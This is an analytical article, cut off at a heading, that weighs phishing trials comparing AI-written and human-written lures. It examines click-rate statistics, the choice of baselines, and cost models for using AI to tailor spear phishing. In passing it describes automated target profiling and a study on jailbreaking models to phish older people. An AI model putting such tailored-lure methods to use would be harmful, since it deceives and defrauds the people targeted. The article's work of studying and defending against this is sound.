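# How much should phishing experiments update forecasts of AI persuasion uplift?

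## What phishing experiments measure and what a persuasion forecast predicts

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted person or organisation to get someone to hand over a password, install malicious software or send money. The attacker's message, called a lure, usually arrives by email, but it can also come by text message, phone call or QR code. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have sent people lures written by humans and lures written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and counted how many recipients each kind fooled. Commentators often cite the results as evidence that AI will make manipulation much more effective. Whether they are right depends on what the experimenters counted, what they compared, and what is being forecast.

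Phishing messages vary in how closely they fit the recipient. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people and profits through volume. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to an individual. The boundary is blurred, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of personalization: little or no personal detail, knowledge of where someone works or studies, and knowledge of their latest projects, interests and collaborators.

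Much of what researchers know about clicking comes from simulated campaigns, in which an employer or researcher sends harmless phishing messages to test or train people. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, says organisations use the results partly to judge their own security risk. The messages are often generic. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 participants, and designed them to resemble broad attacks on the whole organisation.

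### The phishing chain

An attack that ends in a loss has to get through several stages, and an experimenter can see only some of them.

| Stage | How a researcher can observe it |
|---|---|
| Message delivered | Mail server records; a spam filter may block the message first |
| Message opened | An invisible image that loads when the recipient opens the email |
| Link clicked | A harmless link, often unique to each recipient |
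| Credentials entered | An imitation login page |
| Account abused | Records of real attacks, held by the account provider |
| Money lost | Payment records and victims' complaints |

Most phishing experiments record nothing after the recipient clicks the link. Some also count credential submissions, meaning that the recipient typed a username and password into the linked page. This count can overstate how many people gave away real credentials. The company in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) sensibly chose not to store what employees typed, so nobody knows how many entered real passwords.

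The last two stages can be observed only in real crime. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed a year of large-scale attacks on customers of one financial company. Of the visitors to phishing pages whom the company could match to an account, 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after the visit. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound. It also cites earlier work that put the click rate for mass lures at 5–8%, without specifying whether that is a share of messages sent or delivered. Multiplying the two figures gives four to six defrauded people per thousand messages. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different populations, but it shows that far fewer people are defrauded than click.

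The wording of a lure matters most in the middle of the chain. Delivery depends heavily on spam filters and the sender's reputation, and the later stages depend on browser warnings, extra login checks and the bank's controls. Oest and colleagues estimated that, two hours after the security industry had detected a phishing page, browser warnings had cut its effectiveness to about 44% of the earlier level. Better wording in the lure does not stop these warnings. So if AI doubles clicks, losses double only under two conditions that click rates don't measure: the additional clickers must be as likely as the others to type in a password, and the later defences must catch the same share of them.

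### Three comparisons that headlines merge

Almost any careful message should beat a crude mass email. If an AI lure beats one by a wide margin, the gap could come from AI, but it could equally come from care, relevance or personal detail, all of which a human can supply.

Comparing an AI lure with one written by a skilled human is a harder test, and the one that bears on whether machines are more persuasive than people. The result depends on the human baseline, which includes both the message and the effort behind it. An expert who spends half an hour on each target provides a different baseline from one who writes a single email for everybody.

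An experiment that compares AI with and without personal details about the target measures how much those details help. It doesn't show whether AI does better than a human, since a human can look people up too.

In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, the measured advantage of AI depends heavily on which emails it is compared with. The click rate, as a share of messages sent, was 12% for a crude control email, 54% for an email by human experts and 54% for fully automated AI emails. The AI emails therefore did 4.5 times as well as the crude email but only matched the experts' email. The trial had no group that received AI emails without personal details, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the tailoring.

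Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) printed the 54% for AI phishing beside the 12% for what it called "standard attempts", but left out the human experts. PC Gamer then ran the headline *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*. This is wrong because the experts, who were trying to write a good lure, also scored 54%.

### Persuasion uplift and cost uplift

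Persuasion uplift is how much more often a message or conversation succeeds with AI than with the best realistic alternative that doesn't use AI. Cost uplift is how much cheaper AI makes each attempt or each success, whether or not the success rate changes, so one can rise while the other falls.

A hypothetical attacker has $1,000 to spend. A skilled writer charges $20 per tailored message, and 10% of the messages succeed, so the attacker gets five victims from 50 messages, at $200 each. An AI system produces and sends a message for 50 cents, but only 4% succeed, so the attacker gets 80 victims from 2,000 messages, at $12.50 each. The AI messages succeed less than half as often but yield 16 times as many victims per dollar. In general, the gain in victims per dollar equals the AI's success rate divided by the writer's (here 0.4), multiplied by the writer's cost per message divided by the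 AI's (here 40).

The example assumes that the attacker can find 2,000 people worth attacking. If only 50 people have access to what the attacker wants, the AI system finds two victims while the human writer finds five, and the money saved matters little. Cost uplift therefore probably matters more for mass fraud, and persuasion uplift matters more for an attack on a handful of officials or executives.

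Evidence for cost uplift is much clearer than evidence for persuasion uplift. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the price of generating one tailored email at under a cent to a few cents, depending on the model. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts it at $0.002 to $0.004. Heiding and colleagues researched four targets and wrote the emails by hand, which took about 34 minutes per person, or about $11 of labour at $20 an hour. The automated version cost roughly four cents. The AI prices cover generating the email, and the four-cent figure also covers researching the target. They exclude sending the message, hosting the fake page and turning stolen passwords into money, so the saving on a whole attack must be proportionally smaller than the saving on the email.

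The "best realistic alternative" also connects the two kinds of uplift. A gang that mails a million people cannot spend 34 minutes on each, so its realistic alternative to AI is generic phishing. If AI lets it send a million tailored messages, its success rate may rise sharply even though the AI writes no better than a competent human. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) includes a cost-benefit comparison in which automated research on victims could make spear phishing take about as little time as generic phishing. The comparison with a crude email is therefore informative about such a gang, but it is a poor guide to what AI adds for an attacker who already employs good writers.

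### Differences, ratios and confidence intervals

We can compare two success rates by their difference or their ratio. If 2% of recipients fall for one lure and 4% fall for another, the difference is two percentage points and the success ratio is 2. If the rates are 50% and 52%, the difference is still two points but the ratio is 1.04. A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of message succeed equally often.

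Ratios often transfer better between settings, because click rates vary with the difficulty of the test email and a ratio at least allows for a different starting level. NIST warns that a low click rate may only mean that the email was too easy to spot or was irrelevant to its recipients. But a high baseline limits how large the ratio can be. A lure that already catches 54% of people cannot become 4.5 times as effective, so a ratio measured against a weak baseline will shrink against a strong one.

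Chance also affects any measured ratio. Suppose 50 people get the AI lure, 50 get the human one, and 25 in each group click. The success ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1.48. This is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. This result is therefore compatible with the AI lure being about a third less successful than the human one or nearly 50% more successful. With 5,000 people in each group and the same click rates, the interval narrows to between 0.96 and 1.04.

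The interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance. If the volunteers were students who expected emails from strangers, a larger sample would give a more precise estimate for such students, but it wouldn't show how other people respond. A forecaster has to add more uncertainty for bias, because the study's design may differ from the situation in the forecast.

### Updating a forecast

An update is the change in a forecast that new evidence justifies, given what the forecaster believed before. The simplest way to compute one uses odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is

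new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI lures succeed at least 1.5 times as often as those of skilled humans. A new experiment then reports a clear win for AI. If the forecaster judges that such a report is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability rises to 43%. If the forecaster instead suspects that weak baselines and selective publication would make such a report almost as probable when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio might be 1.2, and the probability would rise only to 23%. Most of the disagreement over phishing experiments can be expressed as disagreement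 over the likelihood ratio.

The rule also gives forecasters a reason to track where each figure came from. Multiplying by three a second time would raise the forecast to 69%, which is right only if the second figure comes from an independent experiment rather than another report of the same one. The figures 54% and 12% appear in many places. A footnote in Microsoft's report traces them to Heiding and colleagues, but the company's infographic, *AI's double-edged influence* (2026), cites no study for them, and *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written phishing, presents them as the results of "AI-enabled phishing operations". These sources almost certainly all report the same trial, which had 101 volunteers.

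### What the forecast is about

The calculation needs a specific claim, and "AI persuasion uplift" can refer to several. The narrowest is about how often people will click links in AI-written phishing messages compared with the best human-written ones. Phishing experiments measure this almost directly, though for particular people under particular conditions.

A forecast may instead concern money lost to fraud, and clicks are a poor guide to those losses. Phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other category, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Yet phishing is not among the ten costliest crimes listed by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Investment fraud leads that list with $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company mailbox to divert payments,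 with $3 billion. Phishing contributes to the business email compromise total because, as Microsoft notes, attackers commonly use it to get into the mailbox, but those losses are not recorded as phishing.

The FBI also counted AI-enabled fraud separately for the first time in 2025. Reported losses were nearly $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. About $632 million of that was investment fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau thinks the AI figures may be too low, and victims cannot report AI use they did not notice. Fraud losses also grow with the number of attempts, so a forecast of them has to include cost uplift as well as persuasion uplift.

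Other forecasts concern political opinion. Researchers usually measure changes in opinion by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read a message or talk to a chatbot. The outcome is a shift along a scale rather than a yes or no, and participants often know that someone is trying to persuade them. A phishing message succeeds when the recipient mistakes it for routine business and acts within seconds, which requires no change of belief about anything important.

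The broadest forecasts are about manipulation in long conversations, where a system can answer objections, learn what persuades a particular person and build trust over days or weeks. Investment fraud often works this way. An experiment that sends one email and records whether the recipient clicks doesn't test whether AI can keep persuading someone who has started to doubt.

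## Three views on how far the experiments should move a forecast

Writers on AI phishing draw three lessons from the experiments. Some conclude that AI is becoming better than people at deception, so forecasts of manipulation should rise sharply. Others reply that clicks in a small trial are weak evidence about fraud losses and even weaker evidence about whether AI can change minds. Still others expect AI to bring tailored attacks to far more people, even if no single message becomes more persuasive than a good human one. These views are partly compatible. Heiding and colleagues, for example, argue both that AI will soon deceive people better than human experts can and that it makes attacks far cheaper.

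### A large update: AI has caught up with the experts

The fullest statements of this view are the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues and Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), a report by a company that sells phishing training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In 2023, lures written by AI did worse than lures written by human experts.
2. By late 2024 or early 2025, AI lures did as well as the experts' or better.
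3. The gain came from better models and better software around them. Both are still improving, while people are about as easy to fool as ever.
4. Published experiments test models that are already out of date, so they understate what attackers can do now.
5. Therefore forecasters should expect AI lures to outperform those of human experts soon, if they don't already.

Several tests suggest that AI phishing was at first less effective than human phishing. In a 2023 IBM test, the click rate was 14% for a human lure and 11% for an AI one, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, which doesn't specify whether these are percentages of messages sent or delivered. Hoxhunt found AI 31% less effective than its red team, the staff who imitate attackers to test defences, in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025. Heiding and colleagues judged that three-quarters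 of their 2023 AI emails needed changes to be credible or relevant, and that none of their 2024 ones did. However, the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests that very few emails were rated.

The improvement may also be smaller than the preprint implies. The preprint describes the previous year's models as far worse than experts, and extends the trend in a straight line to predict that AI will soon surpass them. But six months earlier, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), written by three of the same researchers, called AI comparable to experts and reported that fully automated phishing had fooled 60% of participants. If AI already matched experts by then, there was less improvement to extrapolate.

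Hoxhunt's trend can also be interpreted in more than one way. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) pointed out that the click rate for AI lures barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while the rate for human lures almost halved. Hoxhunt's users may have become better at spotting phishing in general while AI improved enough to offset this, or they may have just learned the habits of the human red team. Hoxhunt warns against comparing 2023 with later years because it moved from single ChatGPT prompts to a purpose-built AI agent. The change between November 2024 and March 2025 is better evidence of improvement, since the click rate for AI lures rose while the rate for human lures stayed nearly flat, but it covers only a few months.

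The premise about outdated models is much harder to dispute. Heiding and colleagues ran their trial in late 2024 with emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, appeared in June 2026 with the same 101 participants and the same model. By then, attackers had access to much stronger systems. But the tested model's age doesn't show how much more persuasive its successors are. The trial also leaves limited room for a gain, since even an email that fooled everybody would succeed only 1.85 times as often as the experts' email.

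Supporters of a large update can also answer the complaint that the trials are small. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI lures sent from within the organisation worked as well as those of communications professionals. This strengthens the case that AI has caught up with humans, but doesn't show that it has surpassed them.

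### A small update: better lures leave the main obstacles in place

The case for a small update combines arguments from three pairs of writers, none of whom set out to judge the phishing trials. They are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, and the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay. Put together, their case is:

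1. A lure does no damage by itself. The damage comes from the linked page or attachment, and from what the attacker does next.
2. Technical defences and the difficulty of moving stolen money limit losses more than the quality of lures does.
3. The relevant comparison is with what attackers could already do, so a win over a crude email counts for little.
4. People click without seeing any cost, so clicks don't show that AI can talk them into acting against their own interests.
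5. Changing many people's minds is hard, whatever tool the persuader uses.
6. Therefore even a clear win for AI in a trial of clicks should barely change a forecast of fraud losses or mass manipulation.

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor report that language models wrote persuasive, tailored phishing emails in their own small tests. But they argue that "phishing emails are just regular emails", and that the best defences are email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work on human and AI phishing alike. They also argue that analysts should count only the risk AI adds beyond existing tools, which makes AI's lead over a crude email largely irrelevant.

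In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from the fact that US rules make banks bear nearly all the cost when someone steals a customer's password and empties the account. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse any transfer that requires only a password. To keep the money, a thief needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and forwards it in a form that nobody can reverse, often without knowing about the crime. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires on $8,100. The bank then takes back the $9,000, and the mule loses $8,100.

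Such mules are scarce. The paper quotes Cisco's estimate that there may be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. If this is even roughly right, doubling the supply of stolen passwords would hardly change what thieves earn.

This argument is strong but narrow. Florêncio and Herley made it fifteen years ago, and only about theft from the bank accounts of US consumers. It doesn't apply when victims send the money themselves, as in investment fraud, where criminals rely mostly on persuasion. Criminals also recruit mules with plausible stories about working from home. AI could help write those stories, so it might ease the shortage of mules that Florêncio and Herley describe.

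The premise about self-interest comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because skilled humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. They criticise persuasion tests in which participants only said whether they believed a claim, or at most gave a £20 bonus to charity. Phishing fits their distinction awkwardly. Victims do act against their own interests, but they do so because they misunderstand what they are doing, not because someone has persuaded them to accept a known harm.

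*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction needs to be more precise, which makes it hard to settle. They note that people often give to charity voluntarily, so an AI that raised more donations than human fundraisers might not refute it.

In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay conclude that commentators overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Their evidence about mass persuasion includes a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. With Hugo Mercier, they had made a similar argument about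 misinformation in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023).

Most of this evidence concerns adverts and canvassing that humans designed. It justifies a low starting estimate for AI persuasion. But an AI system that answers each person's objections is a different treatment, so the evidence doesn't justify ignoring experiments that test AI directly.

### An update on cost and scale

The third view doesn't require AI to be better than a skilled human at anything except price:

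1. Tailored lures fool more people than generic ones.
2. Tailoring used to take so much human time that attackers reserved it for valuable targets.
3. AI cuts the money, effort and skill that each tailored lure requires.
4. AI lures are about as good as those of a competent human.
5. Therefore forecasters should expect many more people to receive tailored attacks, whether or not AI ever becomes more persuasive than an expert.

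Julian Hazell made this case in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*. Wealth and influence are concentrated in relatively few people, so an attacker who spends hours on each target will choose someone rich or influential. When each target takes less effort, attacking people with less wealth or influence becomes worthwhile. Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, collected biographical details and generated personalised messages for more than 600 British members of parliament in a few hours. He never sent the messages, so the exercise is evidence about how much effort tailoring takes, not how often it works.

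The 2026 journal version of the Heiding trial makes the economic claim more boldly: AI automation raises the profitability of large phishing campaigns by up to 50 times. The preprint sets out the model behind the claim. In simplified notation, the expected profit from one message is

expected profit = m × p × q − (w × t + C),

where m is the money gained from a successful attack, p is the probability of a click, and q is the probability that a click leads to payment. The costs are the attacker's time t, valued at the hourly wage w that they could earn elsewhere, plus a fixed cost C for things like computing.

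With the preprint's middle value for q and a Russian wage, AI and expert messages each bring in about $1.70 on average. An expert message takes half an hour of work, which costs more than $2.70, so it loses about a dollar. An AI message takes a minute of human time and has five cents of fixed costs, so it makes a profit of nearly $1.60. Since p is almost the same for both, AI's advantage comes from saving time rather than from being more persuasive.

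The weakest part of the model is q, the rate at which clicks lead to payment. The researchers found no credible estimate of it, so they borrowed the rates at which legitimate marketers turn clicks into sales. They left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. They also accept that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

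Florêncio and Herley explain why that could happen quickly. Anyone can take up phishing, so new thieves keep joining until the average return falls, while banks and browser makers strengthen their defences. The number of tailored lures could therefore grow much faster than losses.

Others have reached similar conclusions without a formal model. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* (2023) predicted "a change in both scope and scale" that would make scams more profitable than ever. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, a Complex Systems podcast interview, the software engineer Manish Goregaokar argues that AI lowers the cost of sophisticated cons. People who feel safe because they would spot a crude scam should expect more convincing ones.

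The saving varies by medium, though. In an online discussion after the trial, Heiding said that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than AI for voice phishing, although he expected this to change in the coming years.

Criminals also have to adopt the tools. Hoxhunt estimated that AI wrote only 0.7% to 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024. It predicted that criminal suppliers would soon adopt AI agents widely, raising ordinary mass phishing to the standard of today's spear phishing. That prediction is about the scale of AI phishing, although Hoxhunt's headline is about AI beating humans.

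### Where the views part

Five questions separate the views, and the answers would favour different updates.

| Question | Supporters of a large update expect | Supporters of a small update expect | Supporters of a cost-and-scale update expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was tested, and against what? | AI will match or beat skilled writers among ordinary staff, not just volunteers | AI's lead will shrink or vanish when human writers have the same information and time | AI will roughly tie with skilled writers and clearly beat generic phishing |
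| Do simulations resemble attacks? | AI's success ratio will be similar in real attacks | Defences will stop most lures, whoever wrote them | Real attackers will send many more tailored lures |
| Which outcome counts? | Credential submissions will rise along with clicks | Losses will rise much less than clicks | Victims per dollar will rise even if success rates don't |
| What goes unpublished? | Results for newer, stronger models | Ties and defeats for AI | Attackers' real costs and earnings |
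| Does phishing skill carry over to other persuasion? | Models that deceive well by email will also persuade well in conversation | Success at phishing will predict little about changing minds | Cheap conversations will matter even if AI persuades no better than people |

The human baseline matters a good deal in the Heiding trial. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers, whereas the AI tailored each email to one person. A sceptic can say that AI needed far more information to match the experts. Someone who cares about scale can answer that mass attackers do choose between sending everybody one email and having AI tailor each one. Giving the human writers the same personal profiles would show how much of AI's performance came from the research and how much from the writing.

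The recipients also differ from the general public. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message from a stranger probably surprised them less than it would surprise most people. Hoxhunt's recipients had all used its training platform, which probably made them harder to fool. These differences probably bias the click rates in opposite directions. Their effect on the success ratio is less clear, because training may protect people equally against human and AI lures, or it may work better on whichever kind they have practised with.

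Selective publication could bias a forecast in either direction. Hoxhunt sells the AI agent that won its test, which gives it a reason to publicise the win, but it also published the two earlier results in which AI lost. More broadly, Herley complains in *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong* that the popular and trade press is full of stories about easy billions from cybercrime. A forecaster who reads mainly such stories will overestimate what a stolen password is worth. But criminals have no reason to publish their successes, so real attacks could already be more effective than the public experiments suggest.

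Whether phishing skill transfers to other kinds of persuasion matters most for forecasts of political or long-term manipulation. Heiding and colleagues treat phishing as one sign of a general ability to deceive, and expect persuasive ability to grow as models advance. Narayanan and Kapoor judge persuasive ability by whether AI can get people to make a real sacrifice or do something dangerous. Evidence that the same models do best at both phishing and a separate persuasion task would support a larger update, particularly if the persuasion task required a real sacrifice that participants understood in advance.

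## Trials with volunteers: did AI match human experts?

The claim that AI phishing now matches human experts comes mainly from a trial Heiding and colleagues ran in late 2024. The trial had random assignment, real emails and a human comparison, a combination the researchers found missing from earlier work. But it was small, which weakens its most cited result, the tie between AI and the experts, more than its other results.

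### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. On the sign-up form, participants gave their affiliation and field and read that they should expect "targeted marketing emails". The form did not disclose that these emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers explained the study fully afterwards.

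The researchers then split the volunteers at random into four groups.

| Group | How the researchers produced the email | Clicked | Click rate (share of messages sent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted real spam, editing it until email providers accepted it | 3 of 26 | 11.5% |
| Human expert | Wrote one email by hand for the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| AI | Had AI research each person and write them a separate email | 14 of 26 | 53.8% |
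| AI with human help | Did the same, but corrected the research or wording where they saw a need | 14 of 25 | 56.0% |

The paper gives most of these results only as percentages. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to 101.

In the two AI groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each volunteer, usually read two to five sources and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email from the profile. Of the profiles, 88% were accurate and useful, and 4% described the wrong person. In the group with human help, the researchers changed the wording of 48% of the emails, mostly by one or a few words. Each AI group produced 14 clicks, so the trial gives no sign that the editing helped.

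### What "on par" means

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed "on par with human experts". The observed gap was only 0.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 28 points, so the true AI click rate among such volunteers could have been far below or far above the experts'. The success ratio is 0.99, with an interval of about 0.60 to 1.66. Combining the two AI groups narrows the margin on the percentage-point difference only slightly, to about 24 points.

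A trial this small could have detected only a huge difference between AI and the experts. The researchers used a power calculation to estimate how many participants they needed for a good chance of detecting a real effect. They assumed a large effect and arrived at 100 to 125 participants, which is reasonable for comparing a good lure with spam. But with about 25 people per group and the experts at 54%, AI would have needed a click rate of around 90% to have a four-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant lead. Estimating the difference to within five percentage points would take about 760 people per group. Flyers won't recruit that many, but a large employer can reach them, as in the experiment on 7,700 university staff.

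The trial is good evidence against the view that AI emails were far less effective than the experts', but only weak evidence that the two were equally effective. The result should do little to change the mind of someone who believes that AI is a fifth better than the experts, or of someone who believes that it's a fifth worse.

The result against the control email is much firmer. The AI emails' click rate was 42 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 20 to 65 points. If the two kinds of email were equally effective, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 400 trials.

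The widely repeated "4.5 times" figure for AI's lead is a rough estimate, even for these volunteers. The unrounded success ratio is 4.7, and its interval is wide, roughly 1.5 to 14, because only three people clicked the control email. If a fourth had clicked, the ratio would have been 3.5.

The control email was also a weak baseline. The version printed in the preprint was a request to pay for a workshop that had started in February 2024, months before the trial. The experts' email offered a chance to work on research projects at no charge. Part of AI's lead over the control probably comes from what the emails offered rather than from who wrote them.

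### The experts wrote only one email

The "human experts" were the researchers themselves. They wrote a short invitation to interdisciplinary research that would suit a student or researcher in any field, and sent it to every participant in the human-expert group. The AI group's click rate is an average over 26 different emails, while the human-expert group's rate is for a single email.

The confidence interval doesn't account for the chance that the experts' email was unusually good or bad. Phishing emails vary a lot in how well they work, and in the team's 2023 study, the one that followed an expert method fooled at least 69% of its group. A fair estimate of what human experts can do would need many emails by several writers.

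When the researchers asked volunteers why they had trusted or distrusted the email, about 40% of respondents in each AI group said the personal content had made them trust it more, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Yet the AI emails didn't get more clicks than the expert emails, probably because the volunteers had so much in common. Nearly everyone at a university might be interested in a research opportunity, so one general offer could work as well as 26 tailored ones.

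The researchers accept that their email would probably fail in a company or a more mixed group. AI's advantage over a single email for everybody should be larger there. But a human attacker could also write a different email for each department, or research the most valuable targets individually. The trial doesn't show how AI would compare with either approach.

The AI emails also depended on human expertise. The researchers wrote more than 2,000 characters of instructions for the AI, refined them through extensive testing, and included the same principles of persuasion that they used in their own email. They also tried several models and picked the one whose emails they judged best. The trial therefore compared experts writing by hand with experts using AI. Its results are more informative about a capable criminal group that builds such a tool once and uses it thousands of times than about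 a beginner who types a short request into a chatbot.

### A formatting accident in the experts' email

The experts' email also went out with an error. The researchers meant to link a few words, but in 11 of the 24 copies the link covered the last 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked.

Heiding and colleagues compare this with the 54% for the whole expert group, but 11 people in that group got the faulty version. The better comparison is with the 13 people who received the email as intended, of whom five (38%) clicked.

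AI's success ratio is 1.4 against the correctly formatted email and 0.74 against the faulty one. If the error attracted clicks, the tie may hide a real AI advantage.

The researchers suggest that the large block of linked text may have attracted attention, or that a small mistake may have made the email seem more human. Some people may also have tapped the link by accident while scrolling on a phone, and those taps would count as successful deceptions in the trial. Only one participant mentioned the error.

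The formatting slip may also have made no difference. In that case, chance would still split the clicks at least this unevenly about one time in eight. The ratio of 1.4 is also very imprecise, with an interval of about 0.65 to 3.0, because it depends on five clicks. A formatting slip is unlikely to have nearly doubled the click rate, so much of the gap is probably luck, and 54% remains the best single figure for the experts. Still, the slip is a reason to suspect that AI did slightly better than the headline result suggests.

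### Why the 2023 study doesn't establish a trend

The team's earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, had 112 participants. As in the later study, the researchers recruited them at a university and told them to expect marketing emails. They compared an existing phishing email, one by GPT-4, one they wrote themselves using the V-Triad, and one by GPT-4 guided by the V-Triad. The V-Triad is a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant.

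The study gives each result as a range between two ways of counting, not as a confidence interval. The lower figure counts everyone in the group. The higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey, since they may never have seen the email.

| Group in 2023 | Clicked, as a share of all participants | Clicked, as a share of active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
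| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Expert method | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the expert method | 43% | 81% |

GPT-4 working alone clearly lost to the expert method, but AI tied with experts in 2024. Counting all participants, the experts' lead fell from 39 points to zero. This overstates AI's progress, because AI's click rate rose by only 24 points. The other 15 points came from the experts' rate, which fell from 69% to 54%. Experts presumably didn't get worse at phishing in a year, so their drop probably reflects different emails and volunteers.

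The AI emails also changed for reasons other than better models. In 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4 a one-sentence request and sent the resulting email to the whole group, with little more than each person's name added. The email didn't mention the university, which a small change to the request would have fixed. In 2024 the AI had a long set of tested instructions and a profile of each recipient. A better model, better instructions and more information about the recipients could each explain the higher click rate, and comparing the two studies can't separate their effects.

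The 2024 instructions included the V-Triad, so the closest match from 2023 is arguably the group in which GPT-4 used the V-Triad. That group's rate was lower than the experts' among all participants (43% to 69%) but slightly higher among active participants (81% to 79%). If only active participants are counted, AI with expert guidance had already caught up with the experts in 2023.

This discrepancy arises because oddly few of the people who didn't click GPT-4's V-Triad email answered the follow-up survey. The percentages imply that fewer than one in five did, compared with more than half in each of the other groups. Perhaps more copies of that email landed in spam folders, or more people in that group rarely checked their email. Leaving out inactive people only partly corrects for this, because everyone who clicked counted as active, while people who read the email but neither clicked nor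 answered the survey did not.

The 2023 design probably encouraged clicking, too. All four emails offered a gift card for a coffee chain, and the researchers had promised participants an Amazon gift card for taking part. People expecting one gift card had good reason to open an email about another. Those who didn't click received the same email again three days later. A footer also named the research study, although only one participant mentioned it.

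The models certainly improved between 2023 and 2024, and AI phishing may have improved too. But the change in click rates does not measure how much it improved, and extrapolating from that change would be a mistake.

### A test on older volunteers

Students are an unusual group of victims. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI emails on 108 older Californians from a large seniors' community in the south of the state and a computer club in the north. The volunteers were unpaid and had agreed to join a behavioural study about emails.

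Each person received between one and three AI-written emails, 268 in all. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the recipients but only 4.5% of the messages. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the security company Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to employees in 2024 succeeded. That figure is a share of messages, so it should be compared with the 4.5%. Comparing it with the 11% would make the AI emails look about twice as effective as ordinary tests. Even the comparison with 4.5% is loose, because the recipients and emails were so different.

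The test had no human-written emails, so it can't measure persuasion uplift. It also doesn't show which AI model deceives best. Emails from Meta's model drew eight of the twelve clicks, and those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. But the test used only nine emails, and Reuters says it wasn't designed to compare the chatbots.

The click rate could be wrong in either direction. Heiding and Lermen think it may be too low, because participants knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Or it may be too high, because the Reuters journalists generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Criminals would also pick their best emails, so this selection makes the test more realistic, but the result doesn't describe the average AI email.

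The test is most useful as a warning against applying the absolute click rate from one group of volunteers to the public. AI emails fooled 54% of recipients in the university trial and 4.5% in this one. Even the crude control email did better with the university volunteers, at 11.5%, than AI emails did with the older ones. Age, tailoring, the offers in the emails and the way people joined could all have contributed, but nobody can say how much each did.

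### How volunteering affects the click rate and the ratio

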